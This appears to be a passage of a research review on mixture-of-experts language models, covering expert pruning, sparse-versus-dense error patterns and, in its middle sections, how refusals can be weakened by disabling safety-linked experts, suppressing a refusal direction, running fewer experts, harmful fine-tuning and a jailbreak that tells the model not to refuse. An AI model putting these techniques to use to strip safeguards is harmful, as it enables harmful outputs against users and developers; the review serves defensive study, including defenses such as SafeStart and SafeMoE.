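A model can lose many of its experts and still work, provided the pruning method keeps the few that are indispensable. REAP probably keeps the super experts, because it favours experts with large outputs and super experts have extreme ones. Random pruning would usually delete at least one of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three super experts, each in a different layer, so deleting a random half of each layer's experts would spare all three only one time in eight.

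Zhou and colleagues found a similar contrast when they removed individual neurons. Deleting a random 10% of the neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts lowered its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 87% to about 84%. Deleting a random 25% reduced the score almost to zero. But when they deleted the 25% that their method ranked as least important, the model still scored more than 80% on two programming tests and a maths test.

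We therefore can't tell much about the damage from how many experts were removed unless we also know how the engineers chose them. The claim of near-lossless pruning covers only code generation in two very large models, one of them built for coding.

### Which abilities pruning damages

Zhou and colleagues tested two published models pruned with REAP and found that the damage depended on the task. GLM-4.7-Flash with a quarter of its experts removed scored 55.4% on CMMLU, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, compared with 72.2% for the original model. A version pruned with the researchers' own neuron-based method scored 68.1%. On programming tests the two pruned versions were within 1.2 points of each other, so someone who ran only those tests would have missed the loss on the Chinese exam.

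After REAP removed half its experts, Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 77% of its original performance overall and 67% on question answering. The researchers who reported these figures were promoting a competing method, but REAP beat it overall on this model, so the comparison doesn't look one-sided.

The text that engineers use to decide what to remove also affects what a pruned model can still do. When Zhou and colleagues used eleven kinds of text to choose which half of the neurons to prune from Qwen3-30B-A3B's experts, the model scored 0.6% on HumanEval. When they used only the five kinds that involve free-form writing, with the same method and the same number of neurons removed, it scored 63.4%.

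Removing super experts produced almost the reverse of REAP's pattern. Qwen3-30B-A3B lost more than half its GSM8K score but only 3.5 points on ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test. As with token dropping, the larger loss on maths may come from the chain of steps each problem requires. Multiple-choice tests are usually scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Lasby and colleagues point out that a compressed model can do well on such tests and still be bad at the tasks people use it for.

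Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts existing text, can be just as misleading. Lower values are better, and removing DeepSeek-R1's super experts raised its perplexity from 3.33 to 5.18. That is noticeably worse, but nobody would guess from it that the model could no longer solve maths problems.

A model's test score can rise after a harmful change. Qwen1.5-MoE answered 14.6% of the questions correctly on PubMedQA, a medical test with the answers "yes", "no" and "maybe". After Zhou and colleagues removed the neurons most important for medical multiple-choice questions, it scored 46.4%, still below the 55.2% it would have scored by always answering "yes". The intact model had answered "maybe" to 472 of the 500 questions, while the damaged one mostly answered "yes" or "no".

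Tests of a pruned model should therefore include knowledge questions and long written answers, in the languages its users speak. The tasks in these experiments measured knowledge and problem-solving, so they didn't test whether the model had become more or less willing to refuse harmful requests.

### Do failures stay within one subject?

In the most direct test, Zhou and colleagues removed the 10% of neurons that mattered most for one kind of text. Without the neurons for code, all six models scored at most 0.4% on two programming tests. Without those for maths, none scored above 1.1% on GSM8K. Removing the same number of neurons at random never lowered a score by more than 16 points, so these particular neurons were necessary for those tasks.

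But the researchers tested each damaged model only on the subject whose neurons they had removed. The neurons for code included some that the model also uses for other subjects, and a model that could no longer write coherent text would also have scored zero on the programming tests. To show that the damage stays within one subject, they would have to test every damaged model on every subject.

If an expert works on many subjects, losing it should affect many of them slightly or, if it is a super expert, nearly all of them badly. Mixtral's experts specialize little by subject. Removing its one super expert lowered its scores on all nine benchmarks, from common sense to maths, while removing a random expert barely changed its average. A failure confined to one subject is more plausible when experts specialize strongly, but even then those experts usually process other subjects as well.

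A hosted model normally keeps all its experts, so its users are unlikely to encounter these failures. People who run a pruned copy to save memory face a greater risk. Their copy may write good code but have lost much of its ability in Chinese, because of which experts the engineers chose to keep and which tests they chose to run. Pruning can also cause uneven losses in dense models, but these experiments pruned only sparse ones, so they can't show which kind is harmed more.

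## Whether refusals depend on a few experts

Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but the pruning experiments didn't test refusals. The router may detect a harmful request and send it to experts that produce refusals. Alternatively, it may send a question about explosives to the same experts as a chemistry homework question, and the refusal may arise inside those experts or in other parts of the model.

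If a few experts produce refusals, a fault that bypassed them could make the model answer harmful requests while its other abilities stayed the same. If refusals instead arise in whichever experts the router picks for the topic, no small group of experts would be as important, and an operator couldn't tell from the router's choices whether the model was about to refuse.

### Evidence for a few important experts

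The strongest evidence that refusals depend on a few experts comes from *SAFEx* (Lai, Liao and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Shenzhen University and ByteDance disabled a few experts associated with refusal in four sparse models and measured how often each model still refused harmful requests.

| Model | Experts disabled | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
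| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

Disabling less than 1% of the experts lowered refusal rates by about 20 to 22 points in every model. The choice of experts mattered. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, disabling 15 experts picked by a simpler version of the selection method lowered the refusal rate by only 7 points.

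However, Qwen3-30B-A3B still refused more than three quarters as often without the twelve experts as it did with them, so it must have other ways to refuse. A lower refusal rate also doesn't necessarily mean more harmful answers. For example, a model without its super experts writes repetitive text, which is neither a refusal nor any help to the person asking.

Lai and colleagues also distinguish experts that recognize harmful content from experts that control the response. Simple classifiers told harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately when given the outputs of the recognition experts than when given those of randomly chosen experts nearby. An expert may therefore carry information about harm without producing the refusal.

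### Routing mostly follows the topic

If the router sent harmful requests to a separate group of refusal experts, routing should change a lot when a model switches from complying to refusing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RASET* by comparing routing between refusals and compliant answers to the same harmful requests, between harmless requests with and without an instruction to refuse, and between harmful and harmless requests on the same topic.

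In all three comparisons, routing changed much less than it did between topics. Routing differed sharply between topics even when the model gave the same refusal to both. Zhang and colleagues report that a model's refusals can weaken considerably while its routing stays almost the same.

These results make it unlikely that refusals have a separate route through the model, but they don't rule out that a few experts are especially important for refusing. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs eight experts in each of 48 layers, or 384 per token. If a refusal changed twelve of those selections, the other 97% would stay the same and overall similarity would hardly change. The router could therefore choose experts mostly by topic, while a few of those experts contribute more to refusing than the rest.

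The influence of topic on routing also weakens one argument in *SAFEx*. Lai and colleagues found that jailbreaks, which reword or reframe a request so that the model answers it, made the router select different experts. They took this as a sign that jailbreaks avoid the experts responsible for refusal. But a jailbreak also changes the text and often the apparent topic, which would change the routing anyway.

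### A refusal direction in dense and sparse models

Refusal also has a simple internal structure in dense models. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tied it to a single direction in the vectors that pass between layers. Harmful and harmless requests differ along this direction, and suppressing it makes a model stop refusing. Later that year, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose described refusal as an affine function, which measures position along the direction from a reference point other than zero.

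The same approach works on sparse models. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, found such a direction in gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral-8x7B and OLMoE, and suppressing it made all three answer most harmful requests. They then tested how much of this effect they could reproduce using only the experts' outputs.

| Source of the refusal signal | Share of the full effect |
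|---|---|
| One expert, from any layer | 78% |
| All selected experts in one layer, any layer | 78% |
| One expert, in the layer where the full signal worked best | 54% |
| All selected experts in that same layer | 61% |

These are averages over the three models, each tested with and without safety instructions from the operator, and the individual results differ widely. In the layer where the full signal worked best, one expert reproduced at least 95% of the effect in OLMoE but only 1% to 49% in Mixtral. Marbut and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread unevenly over experts and layers, with some of it outside the experts.

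The 78% figure means that one expert's output can carry much of the refusal signal. It doesn't show that refusals depend on that expert, because the experiment left all the experts in place. *SAFEx* tested whether refusals survive without particular experts. Refusals could depend on an expert that helps the model recognize harm, even if later layers produce most of the refusal signal.

Experts in the layer where the full signal worked best reproduced an average of 76% of the effect without safety instructions, but only 46% with them. Marbut and colleagues suggest that when these instructions are present, attention handles much of the refusal behavior by bringing in information from them, while the experts handle what the model learned in training, but they did not test attention separately.

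The study also examined safety-associated experts, meaning experts that the router selects much more or much less often for harmful requests than for harmless ones. If these experts drive refusal, their outputs should carry more of the refusal signal than those of randomly chosen experts. This was true only in gpt-oss-20b. In OLMoE the difference was not significant, and in Mixtral with safety instructions the outputs of the randomly chosen experts carried more of the signal on average.

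Even in gpt-oss-20b, routing statistics made refusal look more concentrated than it was. The researchers had counted only the top-ranked expert for each token, but the layer runs four, and the first gets only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. When they counted all four, most of the apparent concentration disappeared.

### Are sparse models easier to jailbreak?

Lai and colleagues argue that sparse models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks than dense ones. In their tests, jailbreaks lowered the refusal rate of the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B by 48.4 points, compared with 27.8 points for the dense Qwen3-32B.

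But these figures don't show that routing makes refusals easier to bypass. The dense model uses about ten times as many parameters per token, which could make it better at recognizing a disguised request. The two models may also have had different safety training. The refusal rate of the sparse Mixtral fell by only 23.8 points, less than that of the dense Qwen3-32B, although Mixtral started from a lower rate.

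### Running fewer experts to save time

Sparse models have one weakness that dense models lack, because an operator can make them faster by running fewer experts per token. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) tested whether this weakens refusals. They ran nine sparse models with about two thirds of the usual experts per token on 472 harmful requests, both plain and inside jailbreaks. Another model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether each response was harmful.

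The table shows the results for the seven models in the main test, under a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse.

| Model | Experts per token | Harmful responses, all experts | Change with fewer experts, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 to 3 | 46.6% | +18.4 |
| OLMoE | 8 to 6 | 24.2% | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 to 4 | 43.6% | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 6 to 4 | 41.7% | +0.8 |
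| gpt-oss-20b | 4 to 3 | 6.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 to 6 | 10.0% | −4.2 |
| Moonlight-16B-A3B | 6 to 4 | 86.9% | −5.3 |

The first three models gave significantly more harmful responses, while Qwen3 and Moonlight gave fewer. Accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 1.8 points, so an operator who tested only accuracy would have missed the change. The result also depended on the jailbreak, since Qwen1.5-MoE gave no more harmful responses overall than before on plain requests.

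Human reviewers confirmed the largest effect, in Qwen1.5-MoE, but measured it as smaller, a rise of 13.6 points. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, they measured a rise of only 2.5 points, which could be chance. Llama Guard had counted many partial answers as harmful.

How a model weights its experts seems to explain much of the difference between models. Some models rescale the remaining weights when they run fewer experts, so the total stays the same. In others, such as OLMoE, the total falls and the experts contribute less to the layer's output. All five models that don't rescale gave significantly more harmful responses at some level of reduction. Of the four that rescale, only Qwen3 gave significantly more harmful responses, and only when it ran two experts instead of eight, when its accuracy had collapsed.

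Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues separated the two effects in the three affected models. Reducing the total weight while keeping every expert made all three give more harmful responses. Removing experts while keeping the total weight the same had this effect only in Qwen1.5-MoE. The problem in OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite therefore seems to be that the experts contribute too little overall, not that particular ones are missing.

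The refusal direction found in dense models also appears in mixture-of-experts models. Running fewer experts moved the vector of the last prompt token along that direction, towards the side for harmless requests. Moving it back removed 97% of the increase that arose at the first generated token in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE, while moving it along random directions had no such effect. So this fault can occur only in a sparse model, but it affects refusal through the same kind of internal signal found in dense models.

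### Protecting the start of an answer

When Qwen1.5-MoE ran fewer experts, 101 of its responses became harmful, and 92 of those already differed from the original responses at the first token. The SafeStart method therefore runs the usual number of experts while the model reads the prompt and writes its first eight tokens, then switches to the smaller number.

The researchers fixed their analysis in advance, then tested the method on 889 new requests using the same jailbreak. The table shows the rise in harmful responses, in points.

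| Model | Fewer experts throughout | With SafeStart |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 21.4 | 0.6 |
| OLMoE | 10.3 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.8 | 2.6 |

SafeStart kept at least 85% of the gain in generation speed for batches of 8 and 32 requests. It helps less against jailbreaks that influence the answer beyond the opening that SafeStart protects. Under one such jailbreak, Ling-lite's rate of harmful responses rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart and by 6.8 points when it ran fewer experts throughout.

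### Refusals after pruning and quantization

Pruning removes experts permanently instead of skipping them for some tokens. There is less evidence about its effect on refusals. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used REAP to prune a quarter of the experts in two models, which then lost 30.0 and 51.9 points on GSM8K. They left these models out of the safety comparison because the loss was far larger than REAP's developers had reported. They also cite Szentmiklossy and colleagues, who found that compressing sparse models can make them less safe.

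Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer digits and leaves every expert in place. The same researchers tested the official 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE. Under the jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse, its rate of harmful responses was 8.5 points lower than the original model's. On plain requests, the rates differed by less than a point, which could be due to chance.

The 4-bit version lost more accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K than the version with fewer experts, yet it refused more often, so the loss of accuracy doesn't explain the drop in refusals. But this comparison covers only one sparse model and one quantization method, so other compressed models need separate tests.

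### Keeping refusals through fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals in both dense and sparse models, especially if the training data contains harmful examples. In sparse models, it also changes which experts the router selects for harmful requests. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, found that this routing drifted even when the training data was harmless, and that harmful responses increased as it drifted. This is weak evidence that the drift causes harmful responses, because training could increase both separately.

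Their defense, SafeMoE, penalizes the drift during fine-tuning. It adds a second term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \operatorname*{mean}_{x,\,l}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_l^{\text{original}}(x) \,\|\, p_l^{\text{tuned}}(x)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the last token of a harmful request, $l$ is a layer, and $p_l(x)$ is the set of probabilities the router gives the experts. The penalty is zero if the fine-tuned model routes these tokens exactly as the original did. A temperature setting can give the top-ranked experts more weight in the penalty. To save time, SafeMoE uses 100 harmful requests and applies the penalty only in occasional training steps, so training takes about 2% longer.

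The researchers tested eight models. They trained the first three in the table on dialogue summarization with some harmful examples mixed in, and the other five on harmful examples alone. Each figure is the share of responses to harmful requests that a safety classifier judged unsafe.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | With SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0% | 62% | 5% |
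| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3% | 49% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0% | 70% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2% | 84% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1% | 67% | 4% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2% | 83% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7% | 79% | 3% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 7% | 78% | 8% |

The dialogue summaries stayed nearly as good as with ordinary fine-tuning. On the first three models, SafeMoE also did better than four defenses developed for dense models, the best of which left between 11% and 25% of responses unsafe on this task. But when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE to write database queries instead, 17% of its responses were still unsafe with SafeMoE.

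The SafeMoE paper interprets its results as evidence that refusals depend on sending harmful requests to safety-critical experts. The results show that keeping the routing stable helps, but not that the experts themselves produce the refusals. A router chooses experts based on the vector it receives, so training that preserves those choices also tends to preserve the vectors, including any refusal direction in them. SafeMoE could therefore work even if much of the refusal signal came from attention.

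Developers can also move hazardous knowledge into specific experts and then remove those experts, rather than using experts to control refusals. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method for this called REX. On the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, a Qwen3.5 model's score fell from 83.2% to 32.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Its MMLU score also fell, from 82.4% to 77.2%. A jailbreak can't make a model reveal knowledge it doesn't have, but removing these experts doesn't stop the model from answering harmful requests that depend on other knowledge.

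### Do ordinary expert flips change refusals?

None of these studies shows that ordinary expert flips change refusals in deployed models. The closest evidence comes from Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, who reran unchanged models with the requests in shuffled order. Llama Guard's verdict changed for 2 to 18 of the 472 plain requests, depending on the model, and for 8 to 36 with the jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse.

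Across 84 such comparisons, up to 12.5% of verdicts changed, but the overall rate of harmful responses never moved by more than 2.75 percentage points because changes in the two directions largely cancelled out. Expert flips may have caused some of these changes, but rounding elsewhere in the model could have too.

Occasional flips probably have little effect on a model's overall refusal rate. Several models didn't become more harmful even when running six of eight experts, which removes two from every token in every layer and is a much larger disturbance than the usual flip. But on a single request where the model is almost equally likely to begin with a refusal or an answer, a flip could determine the first token and, with it, the rest of the response.

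Researchers could test this with Ma and colleagues' replay method. They would repeat the same harmful requests under different server loads, with and without recorded expert selections, and count how many refusals change.

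## Sparse and dense models compared on what they get wrong

Most of the experiments so far changed something in a sparse model, such as its experts or its inference engine, and compared the result with the unchanged model. They show how routing affects a sparse model's answers. To find out whether sparse and dense models make different mistakes, researchers have to compare two separate models, and must first decide which dense model makes for a fair comparison.

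### Which dense model is a fair partner

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so the total computation is about

$$C \approx 6\,N_{\text{active}}\,D$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens. For a dense model, $N_{\text{active}}$ is simply its size. Suppose a sparse model has 10 billion parameters, uses 2 billion of them on each token, and trains on 500 billion tokens. At least three dense models could serve as its partner.

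| What is equal | Dense model | Its training tokens | What still differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters, text and compute | 2 billion | 500 billion | The sparse model stores five times as many parameters |
| Total parameters and text | 10 billion | 500 billion | The dense model uses five times the compute |
| Total parameters and compute | 10 billion | 100 billion | The sparse model sees five times as much text |

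Sparse models usually beat dense models with the same number of active parameters. In *Slicing and Dicing*, Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) did more than 2,000 training runs with models of up to 6.6 billion total parameters. Prediction error kept falling as they added inactive parameters, even when a layer's experts held 128 times as many parameters as the layer used on each token. With 50 million or more active parameters, even badly configured sparse models often beat the dense baseline.

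At 10 and 20 million active parameters, however, the sparse models consistently failed to beat the dense ones. The researchers suspected a lack of training, so they trained these small models on 20 and 5 times as much text, respectively, and the results then resembled those at 50 million active parameters. Splitting the dense feed-forward block into smaller blocks and running all of them on every token made the model worse, so the advantage of sparse models seems to come from their extra parameters and not from dividing up the layer.

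Comparing models with equal total parameters puts the sparse model at a disadvantage, because the dense one uses all its parameters on every token. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse and dense models with the same total parameters and training compute. At 2 billion parameters, sparse models outperformed dense ones when they activated between about 15% and 48% of their parameters, and 20% worked best. The margin was a small 0.0064 bits per character on text held back from training. A dense model with nearly twice the compute did slightly better than the best sparse one.

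The best sparse model had to train on 4.6 times as much text as the dense model to use the same compute. In further runs with larger models, the researchers removed this advantage by training the sparse models repeatedly on the text that the dense models trained on once. The sparse models still predicted held-out text better with equal parameters, compute and unique text.

The task scores are less clear. The table shows some results for 7-billion-parameter models. The sparse models activated 20% of their parameters, and the dense model used about twice as much compute as they did.

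| Benchmark | Dense | Sparse, new text | Sparse, repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 31.3 | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| CMMLU (Chinese exams) | 31.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 58.0 | 60.0 | 56.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13.3 | 15.5 | 11.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 22.6 | 21.3 | 22.0 |

With new text, the sparse model beat the dense one on 12 of the 16 benchmarks in the full comparison, despite using half the compute. With repeated text, its MMLU score fell to the level of guessing. Li, Xuyang and colleagues interpret this as a loss of knowledge, but its score on the Chinese exams didn't fall, so the cause may be narrower than a general loss of knowledge. The comparison also has no dense model with equal compute, so it is hard to say how much of the sparse model's advantage survives repetition.

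### Memory and reasoning

Sparse and dense models could have different average scores but still make the same kinds of mistakes, only more or less often. The best-known claim about the kinds of mistakes they make comes from *Mixture of Parrots*, by Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), which argues that experts improve a model's memory more than its reasoning.

The researchers first trained small models on two artificial tasks. In one, a model memorized a phone book of made-up names and numbers. The size of the largest book it could recall with at least 90% accuracy depended on its total parameters, and a sparse model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model with ten times as many. In the other task, a model had to find the shortest path between two points in a new network of 50 points. Adding experts helped little, and accuracy depended mainly on active parameters.

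Jelassi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the difference. In a model with one layer, attention has to pack everything relevant about the network of points into a single vector before any expert runs. If that vector is too narrow, it loses information that no number of experts can recover. They proved this for the simple problem of deciding whether two points connect through exactly one other point.

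A dense model of width $m_d$ has on the order of $m_d^2$ parameters, and a sparse model with $K$ experts and width $m_s$ has on the order of $K m_s^2$. If the totals are equal, then

$$m_s = \frac{m_d}{\sqrt{K}}$$

so a sparse model with 64 experts is only an eighth as wide as its dense partner. With enough experts it becomes too narrow to solve the problem, while the dense model can still solve it. The proof covers only one layer, though, and deployed models have dozens. They can also write out intermediate steps, which gives them more chances to combine information.

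A sparse model can memorize facts with fewer active parameters than a dense one because a fact can be stored in one expert, and the router only has to send the right question there. To memorize $n$ random examples, each a sequence of vectors of width $m$, a dense model needs on the order of $n$ parameters and uses all of them on every token. A sparse model can do it with about $\sqrt{nm}$ active parameters. For a million examples and a width of 100, that is 10,000 active parameters for the sparse model and a million for the dense one, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

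The pattern also appeared in language models that the researchers trained on about 65 billion tokens. With the same total number of parameters, sparse models matched dense ones on factual questions but did worse on common sense and mathematics. Among models that predicted held-out text equally well, regardless of size, the sparse ones did better on facts and about as well on reasoning.

A sparse model looks worse at reasoning when compared with a dense model that does far more computation per token. But it does better on factual questions than a dense model with the same prediction error, and reasons about as well.

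The researchers compared accuracy on 6,319 solved problems from the mathematics training data with accuracy on similar test problems. In models with more than 159 million parameters, the gap was larger for sparse models than for dense ones. Sparse models may therefore be more likely to solve a familiar problem but fail on a new one of the same type.

### Can a model have too many experts for reasoning?

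Jelassi and colleagues found that reasoning stops improving as experts are added. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues later found that reasoning can get worse (*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, 2025). They trained each model on 125 billion tokens of text, with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 ran on each token.

Adding experts always made the models better at predicting text and at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. On the mathematics test GSM8K and a harder variant of it, performance improved up to a point and then declined. More sparsity still helped with mathematics in models with few active parameters, but among models with many, the less sparse ones did better. Another set of models, trained mostly on code, showed the same pattern in programming.

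Mathematics scores peaked at around 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for a model trained on 125 billion tokens. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that in larger models, each expert is trained on too little text. If two experts run on each token and the load is even, each expert processes about 31 billion tokens in a model with 8 experts, but only about 1 billion in a model with 256. One billion tokens may be enough for an expert to store facts but too little to learn a method that works on new problems.

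Reinforcement learning on GSM8K's training problems raised scores, as did taking each model's most common answer from 128 attempts at every question. But with either of these standard ways of improving reasoning, the models with too many experts still did worse than less sparse ones.

However, these experiments mainly compare more and less sparse models with each other, not with dense ones. Changing the learning rate and the initial parameter values also produced a similar gap between memory and reasoning, so weak reasoning alongside good recall is not a reliable sign of routing.

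Researchers also disagree about which tasks test memory and which test reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues count HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, as a memory task, while Jelassi and colleagues count it as reasoning. They agree about factual questions and mathematics, but conclusions about the tasks in between depend partly on how those tasks are classified.

| Study | What was equal | Factual knowledge | Mathematics |
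|---|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues | Total parameters | Sparse about equal | Sparse worse |
| Jelassi and colleagues | Prediction error | Sparse better | About equal |
| Li, Xuyang and colleagues | Total parameters, with 20% active and half the dense model's compute | Sparse better | Sparse better |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Active parameters, with a growing number of experts | Keeps improving | Improves, then declines |

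The third row shows that sparse models don't have to be worse at mathematics. But when Li and colleagues activated less than 20% of the parameters, the dense model did better in every category. After fine-tuning, the sparser models did better than the dense model on knowledge but were still clearly worse at mathematics.

The best level of sparsity depends on the amount of training text. Nakamura and colleagues expect that more text could make sparser models the better choice even for reasoning, and developers of large models train on far more than 125 billion tokens. Many current open models activate only 3% to 5% of their parameters, but these results don't show that they are weak at mathematics for their size.

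### What repeated text does to sparse models

Good training text is limited, so developers often use some of it more than once. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reported that this repetition harms sparse models more than dense ones. It compared sparse and dense models with the same number of active parameters, at 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion. The largest sparse model had 8.5 billion parameters in total.

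For each model size, the experiments kept the amount of training fixed and varied how much of the text was new. The smallest models processed 1.6 billion tokens, which ranged from entirely new text to 32 passes over the same 50 million tokens.

The table shows the average loss of the smallest models, where lower is better. The sparse model ran 4 of 64 experts per token and had 244 million parameters in total.

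| Model | Training text, 1 pass | Training text, 32 passes | Unseen text, 1 pass | Unseen text, 32 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4.57 | 4.27 | 4.81 | 5.48 |
| Sparse | 4.26 | 3.17 | 4.46 | 6.32 |

With no repetition, the sparse model's loss on unseen text was 0.35 lower than the dense model's, so it typically gave the correct next token about 1.4 times as much probability. After 32 passes, its loss was 0.84 higher, and it gave the correct token less than half the dense model's probability. Meanwhile, it had become much better at predicting its own training text. It had overfit, memorizing that text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text.

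The damage became noticeable after about 4 passes in sparse models and about 8 in dense ones. Sparse models kept their overall advantage up to 16 passes but lost it by 32. The pattern was similar for web pages, scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and code.

This difference between the two kinds of model depends on matching them by active parameters. Jha and colleagues found that the harm from repetition increased with total parameters. The effect on a dense model with 200 million parameters fell between the effects on sparse models with 158 million and 244 million total parameters. Much of the effect may therefore come from having more total parameters, which would make any model more prone to memorizing a small amount of text.

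Routing could still contribute. The researchers suspected that each expert keeps receiving the same small share of the text because the router's choices stabilize early. After only a tenth of training, 60% of tokens already had the same top expert as at the previous check, and by the end more than 95% did. Removing a single expert also did more harm after repetition. With 128 experts, the harm was 2.3 times as great after 32 passes as after one, while with 16 experts it was only 1.1 times as great.

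But a stable router doesn't seem to be the main cause. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training so that it can't rely too much on any of them, greatly reduced the overfitting without making the router less stable. With strong enough dropout, sparse models beat dense ones even after 64 passes, although no method fully made up for the lack of new text.

Developers usually repeat only part of their training data, which should limit the harm. In a mix with new web pages, repeated scientific papers did less damage when they made up a smaller share of the training text. The same wasn't true of repeated code, perhaps because code has less in common with web pages.

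These experiments don't show that users of sparse models get more wrong answers, because the models tested were so small that they scored close to guessing on most question-answering tests, with or without repetition. If the effect carries over to larger models, those models would probably perform well on familiar material and unexpectedly poorly on anything new, much as Jelassi and colleagues found in mathematics.

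### Three released models at different temperatures

Controlled training isolates the effect of routing but produces small models that nobody uses. *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) instead tested three released models to see whether accuracy falls faster in sparse models than in dense ones as the temperature rises. This would be expected if the added randomness combined with unstable routing.

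Each model answered 240 short arithmetic problems, such as $(45-12)\times 3+7$, once at temperature zero and four times at each of three higher temperatures. This gave 9,360 answers across the three models.

| Model | Type | Active parameters | Tuned to follow instructions | Temperature 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Sparse | 1.3 billion | No | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
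| Mixtral-8x7B | Sparse | 13 billion | Yes | 30.4% | 30.1% | 30.4% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Dense | 3.1 billion | Yes | 11.7% | 11.8% | 11.5% | 12.1% |

Only OLMoE, a sparse model, became less accurate. Mixtral is also sparse but was completely stable, so Grover credits the stability of Mixtral and Qwen to instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what the user asks.

Mixtral's result is good evidence that a sparse model can tolerate a higher temperature. The evidence that instruction tuning explains this stability is weaker, because Grover did not test a dense model without tuning. That test would help show whether OLMoE became less accurate because it lacked tuning or because it was both sparse and untuned. The models also differ greatly in size, and Grover compressed only the two sparse ones to 4 bits. OLMoE's decline is also small, equivalent to going from 14 correct answers out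 of 240 to 9.

The scoring method probably understated the accuracy of models that explain their work. Grover told the models to output only the final number and graded the first whole number in each response. If a model began by repeating the problem above, this method would grade 45 as its answer, even if the model then reached the correct answer of 106. Qwen always gave just a number, Mixtral did so in about 58% of its responses, and OLMoE almost never did. The problem affected both sparse models but not Qwen, the dense one.

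The types of failure follow the same order. All of Qwen's wrong answers were plain wrong numbers, while nearly all of OLMoE's contained unwanted text. Among Mixtral's failures, about 57% were wrong numbers and 22% included invented steps. OLMoE and Mixtral are both sparse, so the difference between them suggests that much of the variation comes from how well each model follows instructions rather than from sparsity.

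Grover also measured consistency only by how much accuracy varied between runs, which can't show whether Mixtral solved the same problems each time.

### Measuring error overlap

To find out whether two models make the same mistakes, researchers have to compare them question by question. For example, two models that each get 200 of the same 1,000 questions wrong have equal accuracy, but they might share only 120 of those misses.

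| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 720 | 80 |
| Model A wrong | 80 | 120 |

If their errors were independent, model B would miss 20% of the questions that model A missed, which is 40. They share three times as many. The number of shared misses depends heavily on accuracy, however, so researchers usually convert it to a measure that corrects for chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe one called error consistency, which has the same form as a statistic known as Cohen's kappa:

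$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies. In the example, the models agree in this sense on 840 of the 1,000 questions, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.84. Independent models with 80% accuracy would agree on a share of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The result is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A value of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means the models fail on exactly the same questions.

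This measure counts two models as agreeing even when they give different wrong answers. If each question has four options and the models choose among the three wrong ones at random, they will pick the same wrong answer on about 40 of their 120 shared misses. If they pick the same one on 100, they probably share a misconception. Goel and colleagues developed a version that counts different wrong answers as disagreement and also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

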